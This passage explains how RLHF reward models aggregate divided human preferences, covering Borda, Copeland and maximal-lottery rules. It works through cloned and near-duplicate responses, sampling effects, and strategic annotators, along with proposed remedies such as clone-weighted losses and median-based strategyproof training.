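No theorem yet covers the reward models that developers use. Halpern and colleagues note that training often changes the embedding as well as the final layer, so the linear model is only a special case. A model that can change its features could separate C from D if enough comparisons required it. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that their negative results extend to deeper networks on fixed features and to fixed-size transformers (the type of network behind language models).

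A larger network also cannot remove every source of error. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) separates error caused by information about the responses that an embedding leaves out from error caused by preferences that no single score can fit. Better features help with the first but not the second, which occurs in the example of the five people and three colours.

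Experiments have not settled the question either. In the colour experiments by Maura-Rivero and colleagues, RLHF with a neural reward model chose Borda's winner, but the network hardly had to generalise. The papers on linear social choice do not measure how often a full-sized reward model reverses unanimous preferences. Developers could measure this by keeping pairs on which a large panel agreed out of the training data and counting how many the trained model gets wrong.

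## Near-duplicate answers, skewed comparisons and dishonest annotators

Even when a reward model follows its voting rule perfectly, its scores can depend on things other than people's preferences. Developers decide which responses annotators see and how often, and annotators may have reasons to lie.

### Copies of a losing answer

A language model can write the same answer in hundreds of wordings. Halpern and colleagues note that developers can often merge exact copies before training, but paraphrases are harder to catch. The number of paraphrases in the data depends largely on sampling, so it should not decide which answer wins. Nicolaus Tideman introduced this requirement for elections in 1987 and called it independence of clones. Some rules that violate Arrow's independence condition, such as instant runoff, still meet this requirement, but Borda's rule does not.

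*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) demonstrates the failure with three groups of annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry model. The first group, 40% of the annotators, ranks three responses a, b, c. Another 30% rank them c, a, b, and the last 30% rank them b, c, a. When two responses are next to each other in an annotator's ranking, the annotator picks the higher one ten times out of eleven. Across all three groups, 64% of the votes favour a over b, 64% favour b over c, and 55% favour c over a.

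Now suppose the language model writes c a second time. In the table, a response's comparison with itself counts as half a win, as in the proof of the Borda theorem, and a tie counts as half a victory under Copeland's rule.

| | Borda score, before and after | Copeland score, before and after | Maximal lottery, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.53, then 0.51 | 1, then 1 | 42.5%, then 42.5% |
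| b | 0.50, then 0.53 | 1, then 2 | 15%, then 15% |
| c | 0.47, then 0.48 | 1, then 1.5 | 42.5%, then 42.5% shared with the copy |

Borda's winner changes from a to b, although nobody has changed their mind and c still has the lowest score. The copy of c gives b more points than a, because b usually beats c and a usually loses to it.

Adding losing responses cannot stop a Condorcet winner from winning under Copeland's rule. But here the majorities form a cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner, and each copy of c gives b another pairwise victory, which turns a three-way tie into a win for b.

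The maximal lottery gives c and its copy the same total probability that c had alone, so a and b are unaffected. This protection covers only exact copies, and Halpern and colleagues point out that a near-copy can change the lottery however close it is to the original. Suppose c′ is a paraphrase that does as well as c against a and b, but 51% of people prefer c′ to c. The lottery then gives c′ the whole 42.5% and never draws c. This does little harm, because users see almost the same answer as before.

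Near-copies matter more when a vote is almost tied. Suppose 50.5% of people prefer response w to response v, so the lottery always draws w. The model then writes a paraphrase w′, which 49.5% of people prefer to v and 50.5% prefer to w. The three responses now form a cycle with equal majorities, so the lottery draws each of them a third of the time, including v, which it never drew before.

### Weighting each response by its surroundings

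Procaccia and colleagues propose to fix the problem in the training loss by giving crowded responses less weight. Their method has four steps:

1. Use an embedding to represent each response as a point in space.
2. Choose a region that stands for all possible responses, and assign every point in it to the nearest response in the data.
3. Give each response a weight w equal to its share of the region. The weights add up to 1.
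4. Multiply the penalty for each comparison by the weights of both responses, and find the scores r that minimise the total.

The weighted loss is

Σ w(a) × w(b) × P(a over b) × log(1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))) + (λ/2) × Σ w(a) × r(a)²

The first sum covers all ordered pairs, and the second keeps the scores from growing without limit. If the responses are spread evenly over the region, all the weights are equal and the method gives the same scores as standard training.

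For example, suppose the region is a square with sides of length 1, with three responses at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375, respectively. Adding a near-copy of the third response at (0.9, 1) reduces the third response's weight to 0.025 and gives the copy 0.395. Together they have 0.42, only slightly more than the 0.375 the third response had alone. The weights of the first and second responses fall to 0.34 and 0.24.

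The fitted scores now rank responses by a weighted version of the Borda score:

Weighted score of a = Σ w(b) × P(a over b), summed over all responses b, including a

If a, b and c each have a weight of one third, adding an exact copy of c splits c's third equally between c and the copy. The weighted scores stay at 0.53, 0.50 and 0.47, and a still wins. For near-copies, Procaccia and colleagues prove that a new response changes no score by more than any chosen tolerance, however small, if it is close enough to an existing response. The proof assumes that annotators' utilities change gradually with distance in the embedding and that the data show the true vote shares for every pair.

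The outcome then depends on which responses count as close. An embedding might place "take this with alcohol" near "don't take this with alcohol" because the sentences share most of their words. Halpern and colleagues think the method changes the developers' task from detecting duplicates to deciding when two responses are similar.

The choice of region can also change the winner. Suppose a, b and c are the three responses at the corners of the square. With these weights, a beats b by 0.516 to 0.500. If the developers double the width of the region, so that it runs from 0 to 2, c's weight rises from 0.375 to 0.4375 and b beats a by 0.535 to 0.531, even though the responses and votes are the same. In this population, b overtakes a whenever c's weight exceeds about 0.42.

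Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on the prompt "Describe Paris". They used GPT-4o-mini to write descriptions that focused on food, art or romance, and to simulate three types of annotator whose tastes formed the same kind of cycle as in the example. One dataset of 1,000 comparisons contained only these topics. A second also included descriptions of restaurants, near-copies of the ones about food. The standard reward model gave its highest average score to romance on the first dataset and to art on the second, while the weighted model's averages hardly changed.

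The experiment shows that the failure can occur with real text and a neural reward model, but not how often it occurs. The researchers chose a population in which copies would matter, and acknowledge that ordinary answers to this prompt might not fall into such distinct categories. Each response appeared in only one comparison, whereas the theory assumes many. The researchers suggest grouping similar responses into clusters so that each cluster has more comparisons.

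### Which comparisons the data contain

Adding a copy of c has the same effect on Borda's rule as showing c to annotators more often. If q(b) is b's share of the responses that developers sample for comparison, standard training ranks responses by

Σ q(b) × P(a over b)

The developers' sampling therefore has the same effect as w in the weighted loss. In the population of Procaccia and colleagues, sampling can make any response win. With equal shares, a wins. If half of the sampled responses are c, b wins. If 80% are a, 10% b and 10% c, then c wins with a score of 0.53 to a's 0.51. Sampling can change the winner even without a cycle. Among the five people and three colours, Borda's rule selects red if green makes up more than a fifth of the sampled responses and blue if it makes up less.

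Pukdee and colleagues prove that if one set of scores can reproduce every vote share, training on enough data recovers the true preference probability for essentially every pair in the data, however often each appears. Sampling therefore affects the result because people disagree in ways that a single set of scores can't represent. Developers can't remove this effect by collecting more comparisons of the same kind.

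Majority verdicts are less sensitive to how often each pair is compared. Whether most people prefer a to b does not depend on how often annotators compared either response with c, so developers who count victories directly need only enough votes on each pair. If they instead train a reward model on the majority labels, the shares q matter again, because the model ranks responses by the share of contests they win, weighted by q. A Condorcet winner still comes first whatever the shares, but if the majority preferences form a cycle, the shares can decide the winner.

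This robustness requires many votes on close pairs, as the section on Copeland's rule explained. Suppose 51% of people prefer a to b and developers ask a random sample of 101 people. There is a 42% chance that most of the sample will prefer b. Under Copeland's rule with ten responses, this mistake gives b one of a's nine possible victories. Under Borda's rule, a typical sampling error on the same pair (five percentage points) changes a's score by only about 0.006. Ten responses also form 45 pairs. If each pair splits 55 to 45, developers need about 920 votes per pair, or more than 41,000 in total, for a 95% chance of identifying the majority's preference in every pair.

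*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) tested covering every pair in a simulation. It gave each of 100 items a true value and generated noisy comparisons from these values. Comparing each pair once takes 4,950 comparisons, about nine times as many as most of the other methods used. The resulting win counts correlated at about 0.96 with the true values. An adaptive method that targeted the pairs with the least predictable results did better up to about 15,000 comparisons. Above that, covering every pair equally was more accurate. A Bradley-Terry model trained on random pairs needed about 20,000 comparisons to match it.

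Every item in the simulation had one true value, so there was no disagreement for the sampling to distort. In a divided population, an adaptive method could change the winner as well as save money. Such a method mostly compares responses with similar scores so far, so a response's final score would depend more on its results against those rivals than on its results against the rest.

### Lying about a third response

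Borda's rule also gives annotators a simple way to cheat. Suppose 55 of 100 annotators rank three responses x, y, z and the other 45 rank them y, x, z. If everyone is honest, x wins with 155 points to 145 for y, and z gets none. Now suppose 11 of the 45 report y, z, x instead. They still put their favourite first, but x loses 11 points and y wins by 145 to 144. In pairwise comparisons, these annotators could do the same just by choosing z whenever they saw it next to x.

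If both sides do this, the result is worse. When all 55 report x, z, y and all 45 report y, z, x, the totals are 110 for x, 100 for z and 90 for y. A reward model trained on these answers would score z above y, although all 100 annotators think z is the worst response.

Copeland's rule would select x throughout this example, because 55 people rank it above y and at least 55 rank it above z. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* suggests Condorcet-consistent rules as a less manipulable alternative to Borda's rule, but annotators can still manipulate them. Suppose 40 annotators rank the responses x, y, z, another 35 rank them y, x, z, and the remaining 25 rank them z, x, y. The Condorcet winner is x. If the 35 instead report y, z, x, they create a cycle in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x.

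| Rule | Result if everyone is honest | Result if the 35 lie |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | x | y |
| Copeland | x | Tie between x, y and z |
| Maximal lottery | x | x 50%, y 20%, z 30% |

Lying is riskier for the 35 under a maximal lottery than under Borda's rule, because if they lie, they get their least favourite response 30% of the time. Suppose they value y at 1 and z at 0. They gain from lying, on average, only if they value x at less than 0.4.

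A voting rule is strategyproof if no annotator can ever get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that any strategyproof rule is a dictatorship if it picks a single winner for every possible set of rankings and at least three responses can win. In a dictatorship, one fixed annotator's favourite always wins. Every other rule that meets these two conditions can sometimes be manipulated.

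### The price of honest answers

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that existing RLHF methods for combining diverse preferences can be manipulated, including one that adds up annotators' estimated rewards. Suppose response a scores 0.5 on each of two features, while b scores 0.75 on the first and 0 on the second. Annotator 1 values only the first feature and annotator 2 only the second. If both answer honestly, a wins with a total of 1 to b's 0.75. If annotator 1 pretends to dislike the second feature, the estimated total for a falls to 0.5 and b wins. Annotator 1 then gets 0.75 instead of 0.5, and annotator 2 gets nothing.

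In the worst case, one strategic annotator can reduce total welfare almost to zero. Strategyproof methods, which rule out manipulation completely, can also do badly. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, such a method can guarantee at most 1/k of the best achievable welfare, or 1% for 100 annotators. Their argument uses a version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem that allows random choices. A strategyproof method has to follow one annotator or choose between two fixed responses. Following one annotator can leave everyone else with nothing, and both fixed responses may be worthless to everybody.

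To avoid such a large loss, they accept a small incentive to lie and restrict the kinds of problem they consider. Their algorithm first estimates each annotator's feature weights from their comparisons and measures the uncertainty in those estimates. It then takes the median weight for each feature and chooses the policy whose worst result is best across all the medians consistent with that uncertainty. Medians limit the effect of exaggeration. If three annotators give a feature weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the median is 0.5, and it stays there if the third annotator claims 3. The average would rise from 0.53 to 1.23.

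With d features and n comparisons per annotator, the most anyone can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), provided the comparisons cover the possible policies well. The loss of welfare is at most roughly proportional to

√(d/k) + k × √(d/n)

Adding annotators reduces the first term but increases the second. If the developers double the number of annotators, each annotator has to make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same.

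These guarantees require rewards to be linear in the features and the policy to be able to adjust the average amount of each feature independently. This independence may fail for a language model, because more detail usually means a longer answer. The welfare bound also requires the median weight to be close to the average when there are many annotators. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators give a feature a weight of −0.1 and the other 40 give it a weight of 1. The average is 0.34, so adding the feature would raise total welfare, but the median is −0.1, so the algorithm avoids it. Using the median protects against exaggeration, but here it also makes the algorithm ignore the honest strong preference of 40 people.

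*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* avoids the theorem in another way, for systems that repeatedly choose between two options, such as which of two patients should get a kidney. People vote on each choice separately, and the majority decides. Nobody gains by lying, because a vote on one choice affects only that choice and a person's total welfare is the sum over all choices. The method also respects unanimous preferences. It assumes linear utilities and, like any majority vote, doesn't account for how strongly people feel. It also doesn't solve the problem for open-ended text, where a prompt has far more than two possible answers.

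Random dictatorship is strategyproof for the same class of problems, but it can lose almost all the achievable welfare when many responses are possible, as the section on welfare showed. The population-proportional method described earlier allows some manipulation but limits how much a group can gain from it.

Questions of fact offer more protection against dishonest annotators, because developers can check the answers later. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, consider a navigation service that asks drivers which of two traffic reports is right. Drivers might exaggerate to gain influence, as some weather forecasters overstate the chance of rain. The service later compares their answers with data from road sensors and gives more weight to the accurate drivers. Hao and Duan prove that honesty is then the best strategy.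 They also show that the method's regret, its total extra error compared with relying on the most accurate driver from the start, is at most proportional to √T after T rounds, so its average error per round approaches that driver's.

The median rule does worse in this setting. Its regret can grow in proportion to T because it never gives full credit to the most accurate driver, even if everyone is honest. But reweighting depends on the sensor data, and developers have no sensor to show which annotator is right about abortion or about whether a joke is funny.
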